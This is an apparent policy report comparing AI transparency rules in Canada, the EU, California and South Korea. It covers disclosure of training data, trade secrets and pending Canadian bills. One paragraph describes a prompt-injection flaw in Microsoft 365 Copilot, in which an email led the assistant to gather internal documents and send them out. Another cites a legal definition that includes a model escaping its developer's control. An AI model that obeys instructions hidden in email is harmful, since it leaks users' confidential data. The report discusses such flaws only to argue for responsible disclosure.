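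California's requirements are near the bottom of this range. Its law AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and scale of data, the dates of use, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on a particular drawing. The summary may name a dataset and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

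More detail would create practical problems. A complete list of web pages could have billions of entries. A public list of people whose personal information is in the data would itself violate their privacy. A search tool that let people look up only their own name or work would avoid this, but the developer would have to verify who was asking. A match would also need careful explanation, since developers collect much more than they use, and a page in the raw collection may have been filtered out.

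Some developers may not know what their training data contains. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, cites a Washington Post investigation which reported that many developers keep no record of it, even for their own use, because they feared finding personal information, copyrighted works and other material taken without consent. If so, the companies caused part of the difficulty themselves. A rule for future models could require developers to keep records as they collect data, which is much easier than reconstructing what went into a model three years ago.

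Disclosure also doesn't settle the main copyright question, which is whether a developer's use of a work was legal. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argues that transparency requirements alone can't resolve the conflict between developers and rightsholders. The requirements would at least tell a novelist whether a developer used her book, and so whether she has anything to negotiate or sue over.

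### The case for confidentiality

ISED recognized that developers may have good reasons to withhold information. Disclosure could expose proprietary methods, commercially sensitive facts or security weaknesses.

As Hattingh explains it, a trade secret is information that a company has actually kept secret and that gives it an advantage because competitors don't have it. Choosing and filtering data well can save a developer a great deal of money and computing power. If a rival could read the developer's methods, it would get the benefit without paying for the failed experiments, and companies would have less reason to experiment.

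Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, the state's training data law. The company said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It claims that the law takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

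Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal anything so valuable. If xAI has invented a better way to filter data, for example, it could disclose that it filters its data and still keep the method secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries under the law, which makes it harder to argue that any disclosure of this kind would ruin a company. But Hattingh concedes that outsiders can't measure the harm without seeing the secret, and that disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of the public interest.

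On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the company's property claim as too abstract to succeed at that stage. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge did not decide that the law is constitutional. According to Popular AI, an appeal court heard from xAI on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later.

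Canada would face a different legal argument, because its Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not guarantee property rights. The economic question is much the same in both countries. Hattingh's advice on timing is also relevant to Canada. A government that wants disclosure should announce it early, because companies have a stronger objection when a new rule exposes information they developed in the reasonable belief that it would stay secret.

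Security is a separate reason for secrecy, and for some facts a better one. ISED describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that researchers found in January 2025. An attacker could have sent an email that made Copilot collect internal documents and pass them on, without anyone clicking anything. The researchers told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw, and the public learned of it in June. Publishing it earlier would have shown attackers how to exploit it.

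This example justifies a delay of some months and secrecy about the working attack, but not hiding the general limitation. A company can tell customers that hidden instructions in an email may mislead an assistant, and advise them to restrict which files the assistant can open, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

The arguments for secrecy are weakest for the information that users need most. Companies already advertise the intended uses of their products. Anyone can discover the training cut-off by asking about recent events, and ordinary failures by using the product. A company's full record of internal tests may have commercial value, but a list of tasks on which customers should check the answers hardly helps a competitor build a model. Companies are probably more afraid that such a list would reduce sales. A developer that admits its model handles contracts poorly may lose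 customers to one that says nothing, which is an argument for asking every developer the same question.

### Ways to protect secrets and still inform people

Summaries are the simplest compromise. They cost little to produce and everyone can read them, but a company can make them too general to be useful. A summary is more useful if it lists what the company left out and why, so that readers can distinguish missing evidence from a finding of no problems.

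Tiered access gives different audiences different amounts of information. The public might see a summary, business buyers could read detailed test results after signing a confidentiality agreement, and approved researchers could examine the system itself. This suits the credit union, whose security questions shouldn't be answered on a public website. It suits small buyers less well if they have to negotiate for access, and the public benefits little from research that can't be published.

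Disclosure only to a regulator would protect confidential information the most. An official could compare a company's public claims with its internal tests, or check whether it used a particular dataset, without making the tests or the data public. The public would have to trust the official's judgment, and the regulator would need technical staff and the power to demand documents.

Confidential access can also fail if companies can withhold information from the regulator by claiming secrecy. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argue that the European Union's AI Act lets companies obstruct scrutiny by claiming trade secrecy, and propose giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, warns that American developers might likewise invoke trade secrets to escape accountability for their safety plans.

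Canada could let companies keep a trade secret from the public if they described what they had withheld, gave the regulator the full version, and accepted that the regulator might reject the claim of secrecy. This seems safer than removing AI information of major public interest from trade-secret protection altogether. Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, think such exceptions would probably create uncertainty, cover too much and still not work well.

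### Small and medium-sized firms

ISED asked how any measures should account for small and medium-sized enterprises, but suggested no options. The question matters because AI use is spreading well beyond technology companies. In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of Canadian companies reported using AI to produce goods or services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% a year earlier.

Paperwork is a greater burden for small firms because much of the work does not depend on the firm's size. If documenting a product takes 100 hours, that is about half a week's work for the entire staff of a five-person company, but a negligible share of staff time at a company with 5,000 employees. Frequent updates widen this gap.

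Many small firms also rely on what others disclose. A shop or a credit union rarely has the expertise to test a model or the bargaining power to demand answers from a large developer. It may not know that it has become a deployer. Canadian Auto Dealer expects AI to reach dealerships mostly as new features in software they already use, without a prominent label. A vendor that adds such a feature should have to tell the businesses that use it, because otherwise they can't inform their own customers.

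Exempting small firms completely would leave gaps in disclosure where customers most need it. A wrong price costs the buyer the same whether the dealership employs 12 people or 1,200. A small developer can also build a product that thousands of people use for legal or medical questions. The number of users and the possible harm are therefore better guides to what a firm should disclose than its number of employees.

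It would make more sense to reduce the work by having the developer supply a plain-language list of the model's known failures, which every deployer could reuse. The small firm would then add only what it alone knows: what it uses the chatbot for, what information the chatbot can read, what the chatbot may promise, and how to reach a person. That might take an afternoon for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. It will take longer if the chatbot can buy cars or quote mortgage penalties, but a firm that can't describe what its chatbot is allowed to do is not ready to let it deal with customers.

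## Canadian rules and commitments on describing AI systems

No Canadian law in force at the end of 2026 requires the company behind an ordinary chatbot to publish what the chatbot can and cannot do. A federal bill came close to requiring this before it lapsed in January 2025. Since then, Canada has had a voluntary code, two pending bills that mostly address other problems, and a few narrower rules for particular products and for governments.

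### The description duty in AIDA

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The law firm WeirFoulds describes AIDA as a framework for "high-impact" systems, with risk assessments, measures against bias, public reporting and AI-specific offences.

Section 11 of AIDA called for a plain-language description of each high-impact system on a public website. The business that made the system available and the business that managed its operation were each to publish one. These roles roughly match ISED's developers and deployers.

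| Part of the description | Business making the system available | Business managing its operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | How it intends people to use the system | How it actually uses the system |
| Output | The content, decisions, recommendations or predictions the system is meant to produce | Those the system does produce |
| Risk | Measures to reduce harm and biased output | Measures to reduce harm and biased output |
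| Other | Anything that regulations add | Anything that regulations add |

The difference between a system's intended and actual use would have been informative. Suppose a vendor sold software to sort loan applications for quick or careful review, and a lender used it to reject people automatically. A journalist could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the vendor's description with the lender's.

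Neither description had to cover limitations, test results or error rates, though regulations could have added them. A vendor could have described its legal research tool's purpose, output and safeguards in full without mentioning that the tool misses most tribunal rulings. The bill also left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, so companies couldn't tell from the text whether they would have to provide a description. The maximum fine for a company that broke the rule was $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

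In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments to the House of Commons industry committee. They listed seven kinds of high-impact use:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about services to individuals
- biometric identification
- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

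The amendments also added separate duties for general-purpose systems. Their developers would have had to prepare a plain-language description of each system's capabilities, limitations, and risks of harm or biased output, and to publish it if the system was open to the public. This is the closest a Canadian government has come to proposing the kind of disclosure ISED later asked about.

The amendments would have applied to most of the chatbots that people without lawyers use, because those are general-purpose systems. A specialized legal research tool might not have been covered, because the category for courts was limited to tools that help a judge decide and excluded those that help a party prepare, and a product limited to case law is arguably not general-purpose. Its vendor could still have read the description of the underlying model.

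The House of Commons approved Bill C-27 in principle in April 2023 and sent it to the committee, but Parliament never passed the bill or adopted the amendments. The government prorogued Parliament on January 6, 2025, which ended the committee's study and all unpassed government bills, including Bill C-27, according to Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026). AIDA's draft duty to describe AI systems therefore never took effect, and Canada has no experience of how companies would have complied with it.

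### The Voluntary Code and the guide for managers

In September 2023, the government launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, meant to apply until AIDA took effect. The code's stated aim for transparency is that companies publish enough information for consumers "to make informed decisions" and for experts to judge whether the companies have dealt with the risks.

Developers who sign the Code agree to "publish information on capabilities and limitations of the system" for systems available to the public. They also agree to publish a description of the types of training data they used and of their measures against risks. On transparency, "managers", the Code's term for companies that operate a system, commit only to clearly identifying systems that people could mistake for humans.

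The one-line commitment on capabilities and limitations doesn't specify which facts a developer should publish, where, in how much detail, or how soon after an update. Anthropic's 200-page system card would satisfy it, but a web page saying that a chatbot writes well and sometimes makes mistakes arguably would too.

The government's March 2025 companion guide for managers partly fills the gap for deployers. According to ISED, it encourages deployers to tell users about the nature and capabilities of AI systems, including how companies develop, operate and maintain them. A credit union that followed this advice would do much more than tell its members they are talking to a machine. But the guide only offers advice, and ISED's summary mentions capabilities but not limitations.

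By March 2025, 46 organizations had signed the Code, including Cohere, Telus, BlackBerry, OpenText, IBM, Salesforce, Mastercard and the bank CIBC, along with research institutes and industry groups. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which make some of the most widely used chatbots, had not signed. Companies that have not signed may still disclose information about their systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in long system cards.

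ISED acknowledges that the Code is "voluntary and not enforceable". Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of whether the signatories keep their promises. IBM's record score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is weak evidence that they do, because IBM's business customers ask for documentation, so it might have scored as well without signing.

A proper check would take little work. Someone could visit the websites of the signatories that develop generative AI and record whether each has a page on capabilities and limitations, when the company last updated it, and whether it lists a task the system does badly. The Australian researchers did something similar for 110 government statements. Canada could have collected comparable evidence before asking the public whether existing practice is sufficient.

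### Bill C-36 and decisions about people

Bill C-36, which the government introduced on June 15, 2026, would replace the federal privacy law for businesses with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* stresses that the bill has no equivalent of AIDA. The bill does, however, contain rules for "automated decision systems".

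Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains that that term covers any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, whether through fixed rules, statistics, machine learning or other techniques. The duties apply when a business uses such a system to make a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Bill C-27 had similar duties, but Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that the new bill changes the wording of the threshold.

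A business using such a system would have to publish a general account of how it uses automated decision systems, which WeirFoulds says would go in its privacy policy. It would also have to explain a particular prediction, recommendation or decision to the affected person on request. Geist (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, lists a right to seek human review of automated decisions as one of the bill's new elements. The penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and more for some offences.

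This would help someone whose loan application a credit union rejected partly because of an AI system. The applicant could learn why and ask for a person to review the decision. Because the definition includes technology that only assists in a decision, the credit union would still have to give an explanation if an employee simply approved whatever the software recommended.

The same rules would do almost nothing for someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot. When a person asks a chatbot for court rulings on condominium repairs, the answer is not a decision about that person. The explanation also comes after the decision and covers only one case. The loan applicant might learn from it that her debts were too high for her income, but it would not have to include how often the system rejects people who would have repaid.

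The general account could include such figures, but nothing in the law firms' descriptions of the bill suggests that it must. The account could be as ambiguous as the Australian Treasury's statement. The bill also gives rights to individuals, not to business customers, so a credit union that needs information from its software vendor to explain a decision would have to get it through the contract.

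### Why Geist expects no change before 2030

In his submission to the transparency consultation, Geist argued that C-36 is unlikely to improve transparency in automated decisions until at least 2030. He objects more to the timetable than to the duties, which he mostly considers welcome and overdue.

Bill C-36 would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner, who already has staff and experience, to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The commission would grow out of the regulator that Bill C-34 creates for online harms. The new privacy law can't take effect until the part of C-36 that establishes the commission's privacy role does. Until then, the present law would continue unchanged.

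Geist estimated that Parliament would take a year to pass the bill, the regulations setting up the commission would take another 18 months, and the commission would need at least two more years to acquire the necessary expertise. That timeline runs from June 2026 to December 2030 at the earliest, so he expects the law to take effect in 2030 or 2031. He thought a separate privacy bill, enforced by the existing Commissioner, could have been working within about a year.

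The order of events in this argument comes from the bill, but the lengths of the three periods are Geist's guesses. The law might take effect in mid-2029 if the commission hired and trained its privacy staff while the government wrote the regulations. It could also take longer, because C-36 was moving slowly. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), the official record of the bill, showed no debate at second reading during the summer. Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* on September 19 that the bill's fate depended on the fall session. By early December, there was no sign that the bill had reached a committee.

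The government could get some of the benefit sooner by asking businesses to publish their general accounts voluntarily. Quebec already requires explanations of some automated decisions, so lenders and insurers that operate there must have a way to produce them.

### Bill C-34, chatbots and synthetic content

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is the only pending federal bill with rules specifically for chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C 34 the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), chatbot services would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, take emergency measures when a user is in crisis, and reduce the risk that the chatbot behaves harmfully.

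The law firm Torys (2026) lists the kinds of harmful behaviour: posing as a human; posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional while giving advice a user could reasonably rely on; manipulating users into an emotional attachment that makes them withdraw from other people or reality; and encouraging suicide or serious violence.

The rule on licensed professionals is the most relevant to ISED's case study on invented case law, but it would rarely apply because it concerns chatbots that pretend to be lawyers. A chatbot that answers a legal question with four nonexistent decisions, without claiming to be a lawyer, would probably not break it. The rule could even encourage companies to add "I am not a lawyer" to each answer, which does not help users see which citations are invented.

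BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* explains that the bill would require each regulated service to publish a digital safety plan showing how it complies, and to submit the plan to the new commission. For chatbots, this would be the nearest thing in Canadian law to a system card. The plan would cover the harms that the bill lists, so it might describe how often a chatbot failed to recognize a user in crisis, but a service could comply without mentioning how often its chatbot gets facts wrong.

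The bill would probably not cover smaller products. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the bill's targets as large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. Quinn, the car dealership's texting assistant, let a customer believe it was human, which the bill forbids, but the bill would probably not apply to Quinn because it is not a major chatbot.

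The rules on synthetic content would require social media companies to label AI-generated or altered images, video and sound that people could mistake for the real thing, according to privacylawyer.ca (2026). The duty falls on the platform where people share the material, not on the company whose AI produced it. It does not cover text, so it would not apply to an invented court decision. Geist argues that the duty does not fully solve the problem of misleading content. Viewers could learn from a label where a video came from, but not how reliable the AI system is.

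C-34 was further along than C-36 in December. According to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of November 16. By December 5, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass.

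Most of the argument over the bill has been about the minimum age for social media accounts and the definition of hate speech. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, proposed that the bill list subjects that every safety plan must cover, including addictive design and recommendation algorithms. For chatbot services, such a list could also include known errors and limitations. MediaPolicy.ca's account of the hearings mentions no such proposal.

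### Provincial and public-sector rules

Some Canadian rules already give people more than a notice that AI is in use, but Ontario's best-known rule, the Working for Workers Four Act, requires only a notice. Provincially regulated employers must disclose when they use AI to screen, assess or select job applicants, but not what the software measures or how often it is wrong.

Quebec goes further. Since September 2023, a business there has had to tell a person when it uses their personal information to make a decision entirely by automated means. On request, it must also disclose which personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person must have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Similar rules apply to Quebec's public bodies. The word "entirely" leaves a large gap, because the rule doesn't apply when a human takes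 a real part in the decision.

Canada's most complete requirement to describe AI systems applies to the federal government. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to use software to make or support decisions about people must first answer a questionnaire about the risks and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, the department must also publish a plain-language description of how the system works, how it supports the decision, what reviews or audits found, and what data it was trained on.

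The audit results are the valuable part, because they can reveal failures. But the directive doesn't cover a department's other uses of AI, such as a chatbot that helps employees draft emails. In November 2025 the government began publishing a register of more than 400 federal AI systems, which should make it easier to find out that a system exists. Most entries are short, so the register is more useful for deciding what to ask about a system than for judging how reliable it is.

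Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act provides for AI accountability frameworks in the province's public sector. Regulations will mainly determine how much residents can learn about a particular system under the Act.

### What no Canadian rule covers

Two older areas of law address ISED's subject more directly than either pending bill. One is the medical device rules, which require a label that states the device's purposes, and its performance specifications if people need these to use the device properly. The rules cover software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. They usually don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about a rash, because its maker does not sell it for diagnosis.

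The Competition Act prohibits misleading advertising and also performance claims that a company has not properly tested. A vendor that advertises a legal research tool as 95% accurate must be able to prove that it tested the tool adequately. The law therefore makes capability claims more trustworthy, but it gives cautious companies a reason to make fewer of them, because a vendor that publishes no figure has nothing to prove.

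The table applies the main rules to some familiar cases.

| Situation | Rules in force in December 2026 | What C-34 and C-36 would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone asks a general chatbot for court decisions | Voluntary Code, if the developer signed it | A safety plan for major services, with no duty to report invented citations |
| A law firm buys a legal research tool | Ban on false or untested claims, plus the contract | Nothing on accuracy |
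| A credit union's software rejects a loan application | In Quebec, an explanation if the decision was fully automated | An explanation and a way to seek human review, where federal privacy law applies |
| A dealership's chatbot offers to buy a car | General law on contracts and misleading statements | Probably nothing |
| A federal department's system recommends refusing a benefit | Published impact assessment, and more detail for high-impact systems | Nothing, because C-36 covers the private sector |

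The gap is therefore widest for general chatbots and the specialized products that companies build on the same models. In both cases, the user relies on an answer, but no one makes a formal decision about the user.

Outside special areas such as medical devices, no Canadian law requires a company to publish how often its AI system fails at a common task, whether it works as well in French as in English, or which uses to avoid. Developers don't have to warn the businesses that build on their models about known failures, or tell them when a model changes. No Canadian law requires developers to publish which datasets or works they used for training. They can also leave out the date on which a model's information ends, although it would fit on one line and reveal no secrets.

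## What the European Union, California and South Korea require

Other jurisdictions already require companies to disclose some information that no Canadian law requires. ISED cites rules in the European Union, California and South Korea on the capabilities and limitations of AI systems and on developers' safety practices, and it asks which foreign approaches could best inform a Canadian one. It describes the European and Californian rules in a few sentences and mentions South Korea only by name. Much of the information disclosed under these laws goes to businesses and regulators, and the public part contains little about everyday errors.

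### European rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. It puts most duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organization that uses an AI system in its work. These terms don't quite match ISED's. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model and sells it under its own name is a deployer in ISED's paper but the chatbot's provider under the EU Act.

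The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the areas covered. They include employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice, along with AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Software that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but a general chatbot normally isn't. A research tool for lawyers normally isn't either, because the justice category covers tools that help judges.

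A high-risk system must come with instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the current text, a vendor of loan-scoring software would have to tell the lender:

- what the system is for;
- how accurate it was in tests, how the vendor measured this, and what is known to make it less accurate;
- which foreseeable uses or misuses could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
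- how it performs for particular groups of people, "when appropriate";
- how staff should oversee it, and what maintenance and updates it needs.

The European Union requires more disclosures about an AI system's limitations than California or South Korea does. A lender could learn from these disclosures, for example, that its software is much less accurate for people with short credit histories, and have an employee review those applications.

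The provider writes the instructions for the lender rather than the borrower, but the public should still be able to read many of them. The Act also creates an EU database where providers register most high-risk systems outside the product category and include an electronic copy of the instructions. Systems for policing and migration are an exception. A journalist could search the database, though few borrowers will.

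Borrowers would also get some information directly. A lender must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them (tracked in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, 2026). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a person harmed by such a decision can also ask the lender to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Canada's Bill C-36 provides for a similar explanation.

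Almost none of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days before that date, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It is less clear when the right to an explanation starts, because it is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk.

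Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore start using scoring software in November 2027 and never receive the instructions.

### European rules for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the documents a provider must prepare:

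- a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, with the test results, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request;
- documentation for businesses that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
- a summary of the training content, which the provider must publish.

The documentation for businesses has to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, usage policies, release date, architecture and size, the formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. They don't include test results, error rates or known failures.

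The general requirement might still oblige a provider to disclose a serious weakness. But suppose a vendor wants to build a mortgage chatbot for credit unions, and the model often applies the wrong penalty formula. The vendor couldn't cite any item on the list that covers this error, while the regulator could ask for the relevant test results. A credit union that buys the finished chatbot has even less to rely on, because the provider owes the duty to the business that builds the system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that only adjusts a model doesn't usually take over the original provider's duties.

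Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the technical file or the documentation for businesses, as long as they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones. All providers, exempt or not, have to publish the training summary.

That summary is the only one of the three documents the Act makes public. The AI Office's template, issued in July 2025, has providers describe their data sources in broad categories, name large public datasets, and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small firms can list fewer domains. Nobody can search the summary for an individual work. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to publish a summary.

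The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) lists powers to request information, get access to a model for testing, require measures against risks, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with the company. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, a company can be fined just for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information.

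### California's transparency reports

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The text is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in an online archive of AI laws. By the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report containing:

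- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the forms of output, such as text or images;
- the intended uses;
- general restrictions or conditions on use.

ISED groups California with the places that require information about capabilities and limitations, but no item on this list covers tasks the model does badly. A developer could comply in half a page, without any test results. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The bill was a much narrower successor to a 2024 bill the governor vetoed.

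"Large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than US$500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft, respond to serious incidents and use outside evaluators. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Their transparency reports must also summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

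The definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost everything ordinary users worry about, such as a chatbot that invents court decisions. It covers only cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

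A developer doesn't need to write a separate report if the information is in its system card. It may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe and justify what it removed, and it must keep the original for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban doesn't cover false claims about a model's accuracy at legal research.

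Each violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to US$1 million, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB53* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no report would not face one. Even for large developers, the penalties are low compared with those in the EU, where a developer with US$20 billion in revenue risks up to US$600 million.

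### Whether the compute threshold covers the leading models

Whether California's SB 53 applies to a model depends on how much computing power went into it. If a leading developer announced that it had trained most of its models with fewer than 10^26 operations, readers could easily conclude that those models are exempt.

That conclusion depends on which computation is included. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. If a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, each stage is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is covered. A figure under 10^26 would therefore exempt a model only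 if it included every stage the law counts.

If it did, the model would need no transparency report under SB 53. The company could still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough, even if the company never released it. A large company would then still need a framework for its frontier models, but it could choose whether to publish reports on its other models. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because few developers publish their compute figures.

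The EU also uses a compute threshold, but it is lower than California's and serves a different purpose. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, including those used to generate synthetic training data. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but has eight times the EU's. The EU's duties to inform businesses and to summarize training content also apply to many models below 10^25 operations.

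Compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with the same compute. To account for this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

Cheaper models trained with less computing power usually make more mistakes, so the law's high compute threshold exempts many of the models whose users most need to know about ordinary errors. If Canada wanted a threshold for information about everyday limitations, one based on the number of users would be better and easier to check.

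### South Korea's duty to explain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It applies to "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using it. People who only use such a product have no duties under the Act.

All operators that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI, and must label what it generates. Only operators of "high-impact" AI have a duty to explain their systems. This category includes certain uses in health care, energy, transport, hiring, loan screening, public services and the assessment of school pupils. These operators must make and carry out a plan to explain, as far as is technically possible, the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used to develop the system.

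This helps the loan applicant more than the chatbot user. An operator could explain that low income and a short credit history were the main criteria. As under Canada's Bill C-36, however, it would not have to give the system's error rate. The Act also contains a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible.

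South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which triggers extra safety duties. Companies report on these duties to the science ministry, not to the public.

A company can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly C$30,000, for failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that doesn't explain its system can therefore be fined only after ignoring such an order. The government has announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, until January 2027 or later.

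### The rules side by side

The table covers the duties closest to ISED's questions.

| Law | Who must disclose | What | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | Instructions with purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks | Deployers, and in many cases the public through a database | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for smaller firms) |
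| EU, general-purpose models | Provider, with an open-source exemption | Documentation on capabilities, limitations and integration | Businesses building on the model | Since August 2, 2025, with fines since August 2, 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, training content | Provider, including open-source | Summary of data sources | Public | As above, but August 2, 2027 for older models | As above |
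| California, transparency report | Frontier developer | Intended uses, languages, forms of output, restrictions | Public | Since January 1, 2026, by the time of release | US$1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| California, framework and risk summaries | Large frontier developer | How it manages catastrophic risk, and what it found | Public | Since January 1, 2026 | US$1 million per violation |
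| South Korea, notice | Operators of generative or high-impact AI | That the product uses AI | Users | Since January 22, 2026, before use | 30 million won, after the grace period |
| South Korea, explanation | Operators of high-impact AI | Results, main criteria, outline of the data | People who use the system or are affected by it | Since January 22, 2026 | 30 million won for ignoring an order, after the grace period |

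### What the user of one chatbot would learn

Suppose a company with billions in revenue offers a general chatbot on its own model, which took more than 10^26 operations to train. Someone without a lawyer asks it for court decisions about a condominium repair. The three sets of rules would give that person the following information:

- **European Union:** that the chatbot is an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission confirms that this duty has applied since August 2, 2026. A user who goes looking could also find the summary of the training content.
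- **California:** the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a summary of whether the company thinks the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The state's separate training data law adds a summary of the datasets.
- **South Korea:** that the service runs on generative AI, with a label on its output.

None of the three laws would require the company to tell this user how often the chatbot invents cases, or whether it searched for cases before answering. The statement of intended uses comes closest, but "answering questions and drafting text" arguably covers legal questions too.

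The results are very different if the company sells loan-scoring software instead. In South Korea, a rejected applicant can already expect an explanation. In the EU, the lender will receive accuracy figures once the postponed rules apply. California's law doesn't apply because the software isn't a frontier model. As under Canada's pending bills, people learn most when a system helps decide something about them.

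A Canadian asking the same chatbot about the repair could read the European summary and the Californian report online. That person would see the notices and labels only if the company chose to use them in Canada too.

### Early evidence of compliance

It is too early to know whether these laws have improved the information people get. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and are implementing it. But signing is weak evidence about documentation, and the Commission was discussing systemic risks, not how well companies describe ordinary failures. When the code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

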